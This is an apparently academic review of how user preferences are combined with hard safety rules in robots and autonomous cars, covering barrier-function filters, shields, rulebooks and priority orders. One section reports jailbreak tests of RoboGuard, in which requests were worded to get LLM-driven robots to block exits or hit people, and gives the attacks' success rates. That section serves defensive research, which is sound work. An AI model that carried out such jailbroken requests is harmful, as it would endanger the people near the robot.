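For a robot that drives towards a wall and can set its speed v directly, h could be its distance from the wall minus half a metre. Then h falls at the rate v, and the inequality limits v to α times h. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 3 metres per second when h is 3 metres, and up to 1 metre per second when h is 1 metre. With α = 2 per second, it may drive twice as fast at each distance, so it slows down later and harder. The filter chooses the allowed speed closest to the one the policy proposes. If the policy proposes 2 metres per second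 when h is 1 metre and α = 1 per second, the robot drives at 1 metre per second.

A car can't change its speed instantly, so if h measured only distance, it would still be positive 30 metres from a crossing for the car that needs 48 metres to stop. Subtracting the stopping distance makes h constant under full braking, so the car always has an input that satisfies the rule.

Finding a valid barrier function is harder for more complicated systems. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) notes that designers can usually find a conservative one, which covers only part of the safe region. The filter then forbids behaviour in the rest of that region, even though the rules allow it and a user might have chosen it. The paper's method starts from a conservative function and trains a neural network to recover more of the safe region, while a predictive controller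 keeps the system safe during training. It was tested on two simple systems, one of which balances a ball on a beam.

### Tuning the filter with preferences

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used a person's preferences to adjust the filter itself. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, had to walk between obstacles to a goal and used cameras to locate the obstacles. The filter had to allow for measurement errors and for legs that don't follow commands exactly, so it used a stricter inequality:

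∇h · (f + gu) − φ‖∇h · g‖² − a − b‖u‖ ≥ −αh.

The parameter φ protects against disturbances, and a and b protect against measurement errors. When the researchers set a and b to estimates of the worst case, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress towards the goal.

They then let a user's answers determine all four parameters, which had 13,310 possible combinations. In each iteration, the robot tried three combinations, and the user compared the results and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The algorithm then chose the next three, avoiding any it predicted the user would label unsafe. The researchers ran 30 iterations in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, for a total of 120 trials. The paper reports the number of iterations, not the number of individual answers. With the user's preferred parameters, the robot walked between the obstacles in simulation, in the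 laboratory and outdoors. The search caused only minor safety violations in simulation.

This is a much better result than a robot that stands still, but the user's answers weakened the guarantee. The worst-case estimate for b was 0.485, while the search allowed at most 0.05. A larger a can partly make up for the difference, but if the estimate is right, the theorem as stated covers none of the settings the user could reach.

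Even with adequate values of a and b, h can fall below zero. If disturbances never exceed δ, the theorem guarantees only that h stays above −δ²/(4φα). The preferred values were φ = 0.6 and α = 4 in the laboratory, and φ = 0.1 and α = 5 outdoors. For δ = 1, the lower limit on h fell from about −0.10 in the laboratory to −0.50 outdoors. A disturbance of that size is unlikely for a robot that walks at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and the limit moves closer to zero with the square of δ as disturbances get smaller. But the user had unknowingly accepted a weaker guarantee, because judging a few walks by eye reveals little about the worst case.

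Cosner and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately, treating unsafe settings as undesirable rather than catastrophic. That may suit a slow robot among obstacles in a laboratory. For a car near pedestrians, a designer could fix φ, a and b after engineering tests and let the user choose only α, within a range the brakes can handle. If the fixed values are too cautious, the car may again fail to make progress.

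### Steering within the rules

A user can also express preferences by steering while the system runs. Ahlberg and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Human-in-the-Loop Control Synthesis for Multi-Agent Systems*, add the person's input to the system's own:

u = u_system + κ · u_person.

The factor κ depends on the distance d to the nearest region that would break a hard rule. It is 0 up to a safety distance d_s, 1 beyond d_s + ε, and in between

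κ = ρ(d − d_s) / (ρ(d − d_s) + ρ(ε + d_s − d)), with ρ(s) = exp(−1/s).

With d_s = 0.5 and ε = 1, the person has full influence at 1.5 metres, half at 1 metre and about 6 per cent at 0.75. Their influence fades gradually, so they get some warning before the system stops responding.

If a hard rule sets a deadline, the robot could break it by entering almost any region too late, so a system that avoided all such regions would ignore the person nearly everywhere. Ahlberg and Dimarogonas therefore count a region as forbidden only if the robot would arrive too late to satisfy the hard rules.

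The system also learns from the steering. It has soft rules of two kinds, deadlines and areas to avoid, and it plans the route with the lowest cost,

w · (total lateness) + (1 − w) · (time spent breaking the other soft rules),

starting with w = 0.5. When the person steers the robot off its route, the system assumes that they are reducing this cost for their own value of w. For each candidate value, it computes the best route that begins with the path taken so far. It keeps the value for which that route improves most on its earlier plans, and replans.

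In the one simulation the paper reports, two robots had to visit certain areas by soft deadlines, preferably avoid others and never enter area *a*. A user steered the first robot into a different region for a few time steps. The system inferred that w = 1 and replanned, which reduced the robot's lateness from 0.04 time units to zero but raised its time in the areas to avoid from 0.04 to 0.10. The second robot had to make way, and its cost was higher than in its original plan.

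A single correction took the system from equal weights to ignoring one kind of soft rule. A Bayesian method like the one used for pairwise questions would have changed w less. The system also treats every correction as a preference, even a swerve around an obstacle it hasn't detected. The simulation's only hard rule, "never enter area *a*", had no deadline, so it didn't test the method for hard deadlines.

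### Formal checks as training feedback

Some methods use formal verification only while training the policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked the language model Llama2-7B for driving instructions, such as the steps for turning right at a traffic light. They then prompted it to rephrase the steps in a fixed vocabulary, and a parser turned them into a small automaton that served as a controller. A model checker combined the controller with a model of the junction and tested it against 15 traffic rules.

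When one set of instructions satisfied more rules than another for the same task, the researchers recorded it as the preferred answer. They collected about 3,000 such pairs and fine-tuned the language model on them with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The share of rules the controllers satisfied rose from 60 to 90 per cent. Compliance with all five rules the paper reports also improved in a driving simulator.

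Before fine-tuning, the right-turn controller checked for a car from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turned. The model checker found a run in which the light changed and a car arrived from the left after the first check. After fine-tuning, the controller checked for cars and pedestrians together, immediately before turning.

A rate of 90 per cent is not a guarantee, since every controller could still break at least one of the 15 rules. The ranking counts all rules equally, so instructions that break one rule and endanger a pedestrian can rank above instructions that break two minor rules. Fine-tuning changes only how likely the model is to produce each answer, so the model can still produce an unlawful answer for a new task. The verification assumes that every action succeeds, and Yang and colleagues describe no component that checks actions while the car drives.

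Some of the rules are also weaker than they look. For example, □(pedestrian → ◇stop) means that whenever a pedestrian is present, the car eventually stops, so a car that drives through the crossing and stops a kilometre later satisfies it.

A designer could combine training feedback with enforcement by running the model checker on each new controller and rejecting any that fails a rule. The accepted controllers would satisfy the rules within the model, and fine-tuning would reduce the number of rejections. But the training signal contains no user preferences, because the method replaces human feedback with the model checker's results. Adding a user's comparisons to the same training data would let the user's preferences outweigh a rule.

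Rewards derived from formulas can also fail to ensure safety. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites experiments in which this happened when several agents learned together, and uses shields instead.

Newer work applies training feedback to robots that plan in sequences of actions such as "pick", "move" and "place". A typical hard rule, from *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), is that the robot must never put a block on top of a fragile one. *SLoSa* (2026) trains a compact language model to produce plans that follow such rules. Its verifier distinguishes plans the robot can't carry out, plans that break a rule, safe plans that miss the goal, and plans that succeed. These categories are more informative than a count of satisfied rules, because a plan that does nothing can satisfy every safety rule.

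### Checking a language model's plans

Users can state their preferences in plain language to a robot whose planner is a language model, but they can also ask for something dangerous. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter for such robots called RoboGuard. The designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm humans". A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes a temporal-logic formula. For example, if the map shows a person in one region, the formula may forbid going there. RoboGuard then turns the formula into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it.

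The researchers tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a language model's safeguards. Their seven harmful tasks included blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. In simulation, the strongest attack they prepared in advance succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time. RoboGuard allowed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent.

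Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the formula, whatever plan the user's request produced. The proof doesn't show that the formula is right, because a language model wrote it. The remaining failures came from writing the formula, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the second model didn't reason step by step, attacks in the office environments succeeded 12.8 per cent of the time instead of 4.3. The tests used GPT-4o, and error rates may differ with newer, more capable models.

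RoboGuard's stated aim is to follow the user's wishes as far as the rules allow, but the printed algorithm returns the proposed plan only if the whole plan is safe. Otherwise, it returns only the safety formula. Suppose a user asks a robot to collect a cup, photograph a private document and water the plants. The best plan within the rules would drop only the photograph, but the algorithm discards all three tasks. The tests don't show this problem because the requests were meant to be either harmful or entirely safe.

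The same limitation is common in software agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that all but one of the enforcement systems it covers respond to an unsafe action by blocking it, recording it and continuing, or aborting the task. The exception, Agent-C, replaces the unsafe action with a compliant one. None of the systems rewrites a longer part of the plan so that it obeys the rules and still reaches the goal. One obstacle is that repair algorithms need plans in a formal language, while language models write theirs in ordinary sentences.

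*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that every run of its system that ends safely complies with the temporal specification. A run may also end in an error, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the user's task.

Other planners revise the plan after a failed check. *T3 Planner* (2025) computes the plan's STL robustness and, if it is negative, has a language model produce new subgoals, a new timetable or a new controller, depending on which part failed. *EvoPlan* (2026) repairs plans with a language model and checks the resulting path against an STL formula that limits speed, clearance and distance from people. The formula comes from demonstrations, so it may forbid harmless behaviour that the demonstrators did not show. *EvoPlan* ran in simulation and on a real robot.

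Even a planner that could repair any plan would need a definition of the smallest change. Leaving out a task, reordering the tasks and taking a longer route all change the plan, and users will disagree about which change matters least. The repair step therefore needs the user's preferences as well as the rules.

### How filters compare with weighted formulas

A filter works with any policy, including one that ranks compromises last. No choice of weights in the single clearance-and-deadline rule can produce that ranking. The designer can also retrain the policy for a new user without repeating the safety proof.

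Both designs need a model. The 4C method plans around a single forecast of the pedestrian's path, while a shield covers every movement its model allows. The shield's guarantee is therefore stronger, and its behaviour is more cautious. In the corridor, it blocks the step forward even if the person leaves the desk only once a year. A designer can make the shield less cautious by ruling out more movements, but each exclusion is an assumption that a person could break.

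Filters also correct one action at a time, which can give the user a worse result than the rules require. Suppose a dry detour from cell 1 to the doorway takes five moves, compared with three across the wet floor. A robot whose planner includes the rules in its search can take the detour as soon as it detects the person at the desk. A filtered robot may first enter cell 2, go back and then take the detour, using seven moves when the user wanted the quickest delivery.

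A policy can learn to stop proposing unsafe actions only if its training signal reflects the shield's corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat an action that the shield replaced. One gives the action the reward that its replacement earned, so the policy has no reason to stop proposing it. The other penalises the action, which teaches the policy that the action is bad in that state but not why. In one of their grid worlds, only one learner found the best route, and it ranked three actions and received no penalties. With either treatment, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

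A block may also result from more than one rule. In the corridor, neither rule would block the step forward by itself. Without the wet-floor rule, the robot could wait in cell 3 until the doorway was free, and without the doorway rule, it could keep going. A useful explanation would be that the person might step into the doorway while the robot is on its second wet step. The software finds that move when it solves the game, so a designer could store it and show it to the user.

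Learning from comparisons adds another difficulty, because the user judges the drive after the filter has changed it. Suppose the policy approaches a crossing too fast and the filter brakes hard. If the user rejects the drive because of the braking, an algorithm trained only on the policy's proposed actions may learn that the user dislikes fast approaches. The designer should record both the proposed and the executed actions, and fit the preferences to the executed ones.

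## Handling conflicts among rules and preferences

The designs described so far work well when some behaviour satisfies every rule and only one person's preferences count. But a user may prefer something the rules forbid, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together, or several users may want different things. Weighted formulas and safety filters handle these conflicts differently. A third design, the priority order, ranks the rules so that the system breaks a lower-ranked rule before a higher-ranked one.

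| Design | A user prefers forbidden behaviour | The rules can't all be met | Users disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | No weights can favour it | No plan if the score must be positive; otherwise the weights choose which rule to break | Each user has their own weights, and the designer must combine them |
| Safety filter | The filter replaces the action | No action is allowed, so the designer must supply a fallback | The filter stays the same, and the policy reflects whoever trained it |
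| Priority order | The rule outranks the preference | The system breaks the lowest-ranked rule it can | The order protects the rules but doesn't choose between users |

### When a user prefers forbidden behaviour

All three designs prevent rolling stops even when the user prefers them, an example from Karagulle and colleagues, but the resulting drives can feel different. A planner with a weighted formula searches only among full stops and picks the one that best fits the user's other answers. A filter may let the policy approach at rolling speed and then brake hard.

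A refusal is easier to accept if the car explains it and offers a lawful alternative. Someone who wants a rolling stop probably wants to save time, so the software could offer to brake later or set off sooner after stopping.

If a system only adds a penalty for breaking a rule, the user's preferences can still override the rule. For example, if a rolling stop subtracts 2 points and the user's preference for saving time adds 3, the car will not fully stop.

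### When the rules clash

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly beside such a line, a car may be unable to pass without breaking one of these rules. It could wait, but the parked vehicle may stay there all day.

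A weighted formula scores every option, including unlawful ones, but the user's weights can fail to identify the least bad choice. A calculation with the clearance-and-deadline rule shows why. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist. Option P overtakes at once, passing 1 metre too close but meeting the deadline with 2 seconds to spare. Option Q waits for a gap in the traffic, which leaves 2 metres more than the required clearance but makes the car half a second late. The score is again the smaller of the clearance margin and k times the deadline margin.

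| k | Score of P | Score of Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | Q |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | Q |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | P |

The cautious user, who ranked drive A first because it had the most clearance, has k = 4. A controller that maximises this user's score chooses P and passes too close to the cyclist. The user who likes to arrive early has k = 0.5, gets Q and arrives late.

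This happens because the sign changes. The large k that makes clearance the deciding factor between lawful drives multiplies the lateness once the car is late, so each second late counts as much as four metres of missing clearance. Soundness doesn't help, because both options are unlawful.

The user's answers may not determine the choice between P and Q. If a user ranks the lawful drives D, A, B, this shows only that k is between 1.5 and 3. The choice changes at k = 2, so it depends on which value the fitting software happens to return, even though values on both sides of 2 fit the ranking equally well.

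The 4C method of Karagulle, Valdez Calderon and Ozay avoids the reversal by requiring a positive score. Both P and Q score below zero, so the solver would return no plan. Returning no plan is safer than choosing P, but the car is still moving and needs a fallback, such as staying behind the cyclist.

The original version of WSTL, by Mehdipour and colleagues, handles this example better because it multiplies each violation by the importance of its clause. If clearance has an importance of 0.8 and the deadline 0.2, the lawful drives rank A, D, B, just as they do at k = 4. But P now scores −0.8 and Q scores −0.1, so the cautious user gets Q.

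This version still only trades one violation against another. With the same weights, P would score higher than Q if Q made the car more than four seconds late. A user who cares mostly about the deadline might have the weights 0.2 and 0.8, which give P a score of −0.2 and Q a score of −0.4. The car would then follow its passenger's preference and pass too close to the cyclist, who bears the risk.

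Mehdipour and colleagues apply their importance weights to a car that must reach a target within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of road. One trajectory drives through the blocked stretch and another leaves the lane. Using a score that averages violations over time, they give each trajectory −0.25 on the rule it breaks, then multiply that score by the rule's weight. If avoiding the blocked stretch has the larger weight, the trajectory that leaves the lane scores higher. However, their controller synthesis also requires a positive score, so the software could not return either trajectory unless a designer removed that requirement.

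### Why a large weight is not a priority

A weighted sum of violations, a common way to handle soft rules, has the same problem. Suppose one manoeuvre violates a clearance rule by 0.2 and another violates a comfort rule by 3. With a weight of 10 on clearance and 1 on comfort, the weighted violations are 2 and 3, so the system chooses the manoeuvre that violates the clearance rule, even though that rule has ten times the weight.

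Raising the clearance weight to 20 reverses this choice, but a comfort violation of 5 would reverse it again. A fixed weight can guarantee priority only if the violations have known limits. If clearance violations are never smaller than 0.2 and comfort violations never exceed 10, any weight above 50 is enough. If a clearance violation can be as small as 0.001, the weight must exceed 10,000, and the solver's rounding errors may affect the result.

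A strict order needs no such limits. It ranks options by clearance first, and by comfort only if they tie on clearance. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the next.

However, a strict order allows any violation of a lower rule for the smallest gain on a higher one. For example, a car would brake as hard as possible to avoid passing a millimetre too close. The designer can reduce this problem by rounding clearance violations to steps of, say, 10 centimetres.

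The steps must be fixed in advance. If the software instead treated any two violations within 10 centimetres of each other as equal and let comfort decide between them, it could be left with no best option. For example, three options might have clearance violations of 0, 8 and 16 centimetres, with comfort improving as the violation grows. The 16-centimetre option would beat the 8-centimetre option on comfort, and the 8-centimetre option would beat the option without a violation on comfort, but the option without a violation would beat the 16-centimetre option on clearance.

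### Minimum-violation planning

Minimum-violation planning uses an order of this kind to choose a trajectory when no trajectory satisfies every rule. A designer can add a user's preferences in the last step:

1. Find the smallest possible violation of the highest-ranked rule.
2. Hold that violation at its minimum and find the smallest possible violation of the next rule, continuing down the order.
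3. Among the trajectories that remain, choose the one with the best user score.

In the example of the car behind the cyclist, clearance ranks above the deadline, so the first step eliminates P and leaves Q, whatever the user's weights. The user's score in the last step should leave out any clause the car has to break. Otherwise that clause's negative margin would determine the score, and the weights could again lead the system to the wrong choice.

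Some methods that go by this name use numerical weights instead of a strict order. Mehdipour and colleagues describe earlier work that assigns larger weights to higher-priority rules. A designer who needs a strict order would need to check that the weights are large enough to guarantee it.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the priority system they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every trajectory a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance, so the rule also specifies what the car should do if it has to break it. A speed limit, for example, can count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, so a car that must speed does so as briefly as possible. For collisions with people, the researchers suggest measuring the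 kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

Even if every trajectory breaks a rule, a car that follows a rulebook still chooses one that no other trajectory beats. The rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four ways to approach an obstacle:

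| Trajectory | Gets past | Stays in lane | Keeps its distance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | Yes | No | Shortest |
| b | Yes | Yes | No | Second shortest |
| c | Yes | No | Yes | Second longest |
| d | Yes | No | Yes | Longest |

Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and distance from the obstacle lie in between, with no ranking between the two. Trajectory b is therefore better than a, and c is better than d, which is better than a. The rulebook doesn't rank b against c or d.

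Ranking lane keeping above distance gives the order b, c, d, a, while the opposite ranking gives c, d, b, a. In the researchers' planning experiments for a Renault Zoe, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle under the first ranking, and crossed the lane boundary under the second. Both rankings put getting past the obstacle first, so the car breaks a rule rather than waiting. Another designer might reasonably put waiting first, at least for a minute or two.

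A designer can extend a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one cost, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers could extend it in these ways without reversing any of its strict preferences.

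A designer can also use the theorem for personalisation by turning the user's weighted score r into a rule with the violation exp(−r), which is always positive and shrinks as the score rises. If this rule ranks lowest, it affects only the choice among trajectories that tie on every other rule. It can't decide between b and c, because they differ on two higher rules that are not ranked against each other. To let users choose between staying in the lane and keeping distance, the designer must offer the ranking of those two rules as a setting.

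Merging two rules of equal rank could give users another kind of setting to adjust. In one experiment, the planner had to change lanes before a junction with a stationary vehicle in the way. The researchers added the cost of changing lanes too near the junction to c times the cost of turning, and the planned path depended on c. A user could choose c within a safe range, since it affects only how the car balances the two rules.

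Users' behaviour can also determine a number inside a rule. Censi and colleagues suggest using data to learn the minimum distance cars should keep from obstacles, so that they adapt to the local driving culture. They argue that this never compromises safety, even if someone supplies misleading data, because the safety rules rank higher. This is true only of dangers that the higher rules cover. If misleading data reduced the learned distance to zero, a rule against collisions would still apply, but the car could pass within centimetres of a parked car whose door is about to open.

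The researchers report that nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### Orders under uncertainty

The planners above assume that each choice leads to a known trajectory. When outcomes are uncertain, each controller produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and the designer has to decide which distribution is better. Researchers usually model such systems as Markov decision processes, in which the probability of reaching each next state is known for every action.

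One approach gives each outcome a numerical score and compares controllers by their average scores. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) defines a language for ranking temporal goals and computes the controller with the lowest expected dissatisfaction score. Averaging allows any two controllers to be compared, but the result depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. If the best, middle and worst outcomes have dissatisfaction scores of 1, 2 and 3, an even chance of the best or the worst ties with a certain middle outcome. If the worst outcome scores 10 instead, the certain middle outcome is better.

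Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, use only the order, and they allow some outcomes to be incomparable. In their example, a robot bee with a limited battery pollinates a garden of tulips, daisies and orchids. Its owner distinguishes four outcomes:

- p₁: tulips first, then at least one other type
- p₂: two types, starting with daisies or orchids
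- p₃: only tulips
- p₄: at most one type, and not tulips.

The owner likes p₁ best and p₄ least, and can't compare p₂ with p₃. An automaton reads the robot's run and records which outcome it has reached so far. The software combines this automaton with the model of the garden and then compares controllers. One controller dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to achieve that outcome or a better one, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Four made-up controllers show how this works:

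| Controller | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₁ or p₂ | p₁ or p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| II | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| III | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| IV | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Controller I dominates III because it has a higher probability in the p₁ column and in the last two columns. Neither I nor II dominates the other. Rahmani and colleagues prove that a controller is undominated exactly when it is Pareto-optimal for these probabilities, meaning that no probability can rise without another falling. Existing solvers can therefore find the undominated controllers.

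Controller IV has almost a 50% chance of the worst outcome, but no other controller in the table dominates it, because its chance of the best outcome is one percentage point higher than that of I or II. This hardly matters in a garden, but if p₄ were a collision, the designer would need a separate limit on its probability, such as the 1 − ε guarantee described in the background section. The user could then choose among the undominated controllers that meet the limit.

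### Uncertain weights

A solver can also use weights to choose among Pareto-optimal controllers, but people may not know their own weights precisely. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) give each weight a range instead of a single value. Their objectives are expected totals, such as distance travelled or risk encountered.

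In their example, a rescue robot has to reach a victim by a short route while passing few fires. The weight on distance must be between 0.2 and 0.7, the weight on risk must be between 0.5 and 0.9, and the two must add up to 1. The possible weights therefore range from 0.2 on distance and 0.8 on risk to 0.5 on each. The software computes the best route at each end of this range. One route has an expected length of 6.66 road blocks and passes 1.12 fires on average, while the other is expected to take 8.89 blocks and passes none.

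The next step uses a MILP to find a multi-strategy, which may allow several actions in each state. The multi-strategy allows as many actions as possible while keeping each expected total within the limits set by the two routes, whichever allowed actions the robot takes. In the example, both routes remain available, so the robot can choose between them at the junction where they part.

The guarantee covers each total separately. A permitted route could therefore be as long as the safe one and as risky as the short one, even though no weights would favour it. The limit on risk comes from the user's weights, so it isn't a safety rule. A designer who wants the robot to avoid fires altogether must add a separate constraint.

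Chen and colleagues tested the method on models of a drone, a scheduling task and a protocol for forming teams. On a laptop, the solver handled a drone model with 113,901 states in 44 seconds or less, but it failed within an hour on a team model with only 12,475 states. The paper's introduction mentions models with more than a million states, but its results include none that large.

The researchers also ran an online study with 100 people. Participants stated their preferences about distance, risk and collecting packages in four ways: as percentages, on rating scales, by comparing pairs of objectives and by comparing routes. The software combined the answers into ranges. Participants then preferred a route based on their own answers over an arbitrary route 63 per cent of the time. The rate was between 59 and 71 per cent on the three maps.

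These results show that the answers contained useful information, but an arbitrary route is a weak baseline. A stronger test would compare against a route based on another participant's answers. Participants rated a multi-strategy as more informative than a single route in 71 per cent of answers and more satisfying in 56 per cent, but they didn't like it significantly more. A passenger who just wants to arrive may not want to see several possible routes.

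### When users disagree

Chen and colleagues point out that a range of weights can also represent the preferences of several people. The designer can see from the range which options are still open, but someone has to choose among them. If one rescuer prefers the short route and another the safe one, a multi-strategy that allows both doesn't settle their disagreement.

Averaging the passengers' weights is arbitrary because the result depends on which way round the designer writes the ratio k. Suppose two passengers share a car, one with k = 4 and the other with k = 0.5, and the clearance and deadline margins can again add up to at most 5. Alone, the passengers would get clearance margins of 4 and 1.67 metres. Averaging k gives 2.25 and a margin of 3.46 metres, but averaging 1/k gives a margin of 2.35 metres. Adding the passengers' scores is also arbitrary, because multiplying all of one passenger's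 weights by ten leaves that passenger's ranking unchanged but makes their score count ten times as much.

Voting avoids these problems of scale. Under the simple clearance-and-deadline rule, each passenger has a favourite balance and likes a drive less the further it is from that balance. With an odd number of passengers, the favourite drive of the passenger with the median k beats every other drive in a majority vote.

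Majority voting between pairs of drives can fail to pick a winner when the formula is more expressive. For example, writing the rule twice with "or" between the copies makes the ranking B, A, D possible. If three passengers rank the drives A, D, B; D, B, A; and B, A, D, then A beats D, D beats B and B beats A, each by two votes to one. The designer then needs another procedure, such as letting passengers take turns.

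Pooling everyone's answers before fitting the weights makes the fitting software treat disagreements between people as one person's inconsistency. It also gives the most influence to whoever answers the most questions. Storing a separate profile for each person avoids both problems and lets the designer choose openly how to combine the profiles.

If every passenger's score is sound and the car chooses only among lawful drives, none of these methods can make it prefer an unlawful drive to a lawful one. The passengers' disagreement then concerns comfort, time and how much extra margin the car leaves. That margin also matters to pedestrians and cyclists, who give no preference feedback. Only the hard rules and minimum margins protect them from the passengers' choices.

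### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't decide the most important priorities. In their view, national or global regulations should set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability, following an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then choose the rest. They fix human safety as the top priority and treat every other priority between groups of rules as open to discussion.

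In one experiment, the way a rulebook ranks collisions changes what a car does when it can't avoid one. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when it suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. It can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it can't avoid a collision. If the rulebook treats all collisions equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake. If the rulebook ranks collisions for which the car is at fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

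A company that pays for the accidents its cars cause has a financial interest in the second ranking. The people in the vehicles might prefer the slower collision. Fault arguably matters too, since swerving endangers someone who was driving correctly. Neither a manufacturer nor a single car owner is well placed to decide this for everyone on the road.

Letting users influence the priority order is most justified when they bear the consequences. Some passengers would rather arrive late than feel sick, and others would accept a rough ride to catch a train. Engineers have no special knowledge of which matters more to a given passenger. Giving users some control may also make them less likely to switch the system off and drive themselves, possibly less safely.

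The case against letting users set priorities among rules is strongest for rules that protect other people. Karagulle and colleagues warn that a user's misjudgement of safety can be fatal for everyone nearby. Misjudgement is more likely for emergencies, because users would have to choose in advance between situations they have probably never experienced. Cars with different priorities would also be harder for other drivers to predict. And a user's consent doesn't make a behaviour lawful, as Tesla's recall of its optional rolling stop showed.

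Regulators could rank the rules that protect people and assign fault, while users rank those that affect only the passengers, such as smoothness and punctuality. Rules like lane keeping and distance from parked vehicles fall in between. For these, a regulator could approve a few rankings and let the manufacturer or the user choose among them, as long as the designer tests the car under every ranking offered.

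## Testing the result and stating what is guaranteed

No manufacturer can promise that a personalised car will obey the rules in all circumstances. The methods described so far support a narrower, conditional claim. For a rule about keeping clear of pedestrians, it could read:

*Within its operating conditions, and for any positive weights, the car stays at least two metres from every pedestrian, provided that the formula says what its authors meant, the model is accurate enough, perception reports the relevant facts correctly, the solver returns in time and the vehicle follows the plan.*

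Engineers call the operating conditions the operational design domain. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe it as the conditions and behavioural assumptions under which engineers can expect a system to operate safely. For aircraft collision avoidance, it includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. For a car, it might include the heaviest rain, the top speed and the fastest pace at which a pedestrian may step into the road, because "normal traffic" would be too vague to test.

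Each of the five conditions can fail while the other four hold, so each needs its own test.

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The formula says what was meant | Compare its verdicts on test drives with those of someone who knows the rule but has not seen the formula | Any disagreement that turns out to be the formula's fault |
| The model is accurate enough | Feed the inputs from real drives into the model and compare its predictions with what happened | An error larger than the safety margin allows for |
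| Perception reports the relevant facts | Compare its output with positions measured by other means | A missed pedestrian, or a distance overestimated by more than the margin |
| The solver returns in time | Run the hardest scenes on the car's own computer | A missed deadline without a safe fallback |
| The vehicle follows the plan | Drive planned paths on wet roads, with worn tyres and a full load | A deviation larger than the margin allows for |

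If each condition fails on at most a known share of drives, the car can break the rule on at most the sum of those shares. With 1 per cent for perception and 0.1 per cent for each of the other four, the sum is 1.4 per cent. A better proof about the controller would not reduce the 1 per cent for perception.

For most of these tests, the worst result matters more than the average. Suppose a car computes ten plans per second and the solver misses its deadline once in 10,000 plans. The average solving time may be excellent, but the car misses a deadline about every 17 minutes. Testers should therefore also delay the solver on purpose and check that the fallback works. The path-following test matters most for plans computed entirely in advance because, as Yin and colleagues note, these plans assume perfect execution.

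Testers need to run the complete system as well as its components, because components that pass tests separately can still fail together. In one case, such components left a slow-moving vehicle stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

### When perception is wrong

Soundness applies to the trajectory the software computes with, which may differ from the one the car drives. Suppose a pedestrian is 1.7 metres away but the camera system reports 2.8 metres. Under a two-metre rule, the computed robustness is 0.8 but the true robustness is −0.3, so the car breaks the rule even though the controller has no fault.

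Failing to detect the pedestrian at all is worse, because the crossing rule of Karagulle and colleagues constrains the car only while the software registers a pedestrian. If the camera misses her, the car can drive through the crossing at full speed without lowering its score, and a monitor that relies on the same camera will not report a violation.

A larger safety margin can compensate for some perception errors, such as a bounded overestimate of the distance to a pedestrian, as it does for path-following errors. If the system detects people up to 0.3 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h needs another 4.2 metres to stop. But a larger margin can't protect a pedestrian the system never detects. That requires a second kind of sensor with different weaknesses, or driving slowly wherever parked cars could hide someone.

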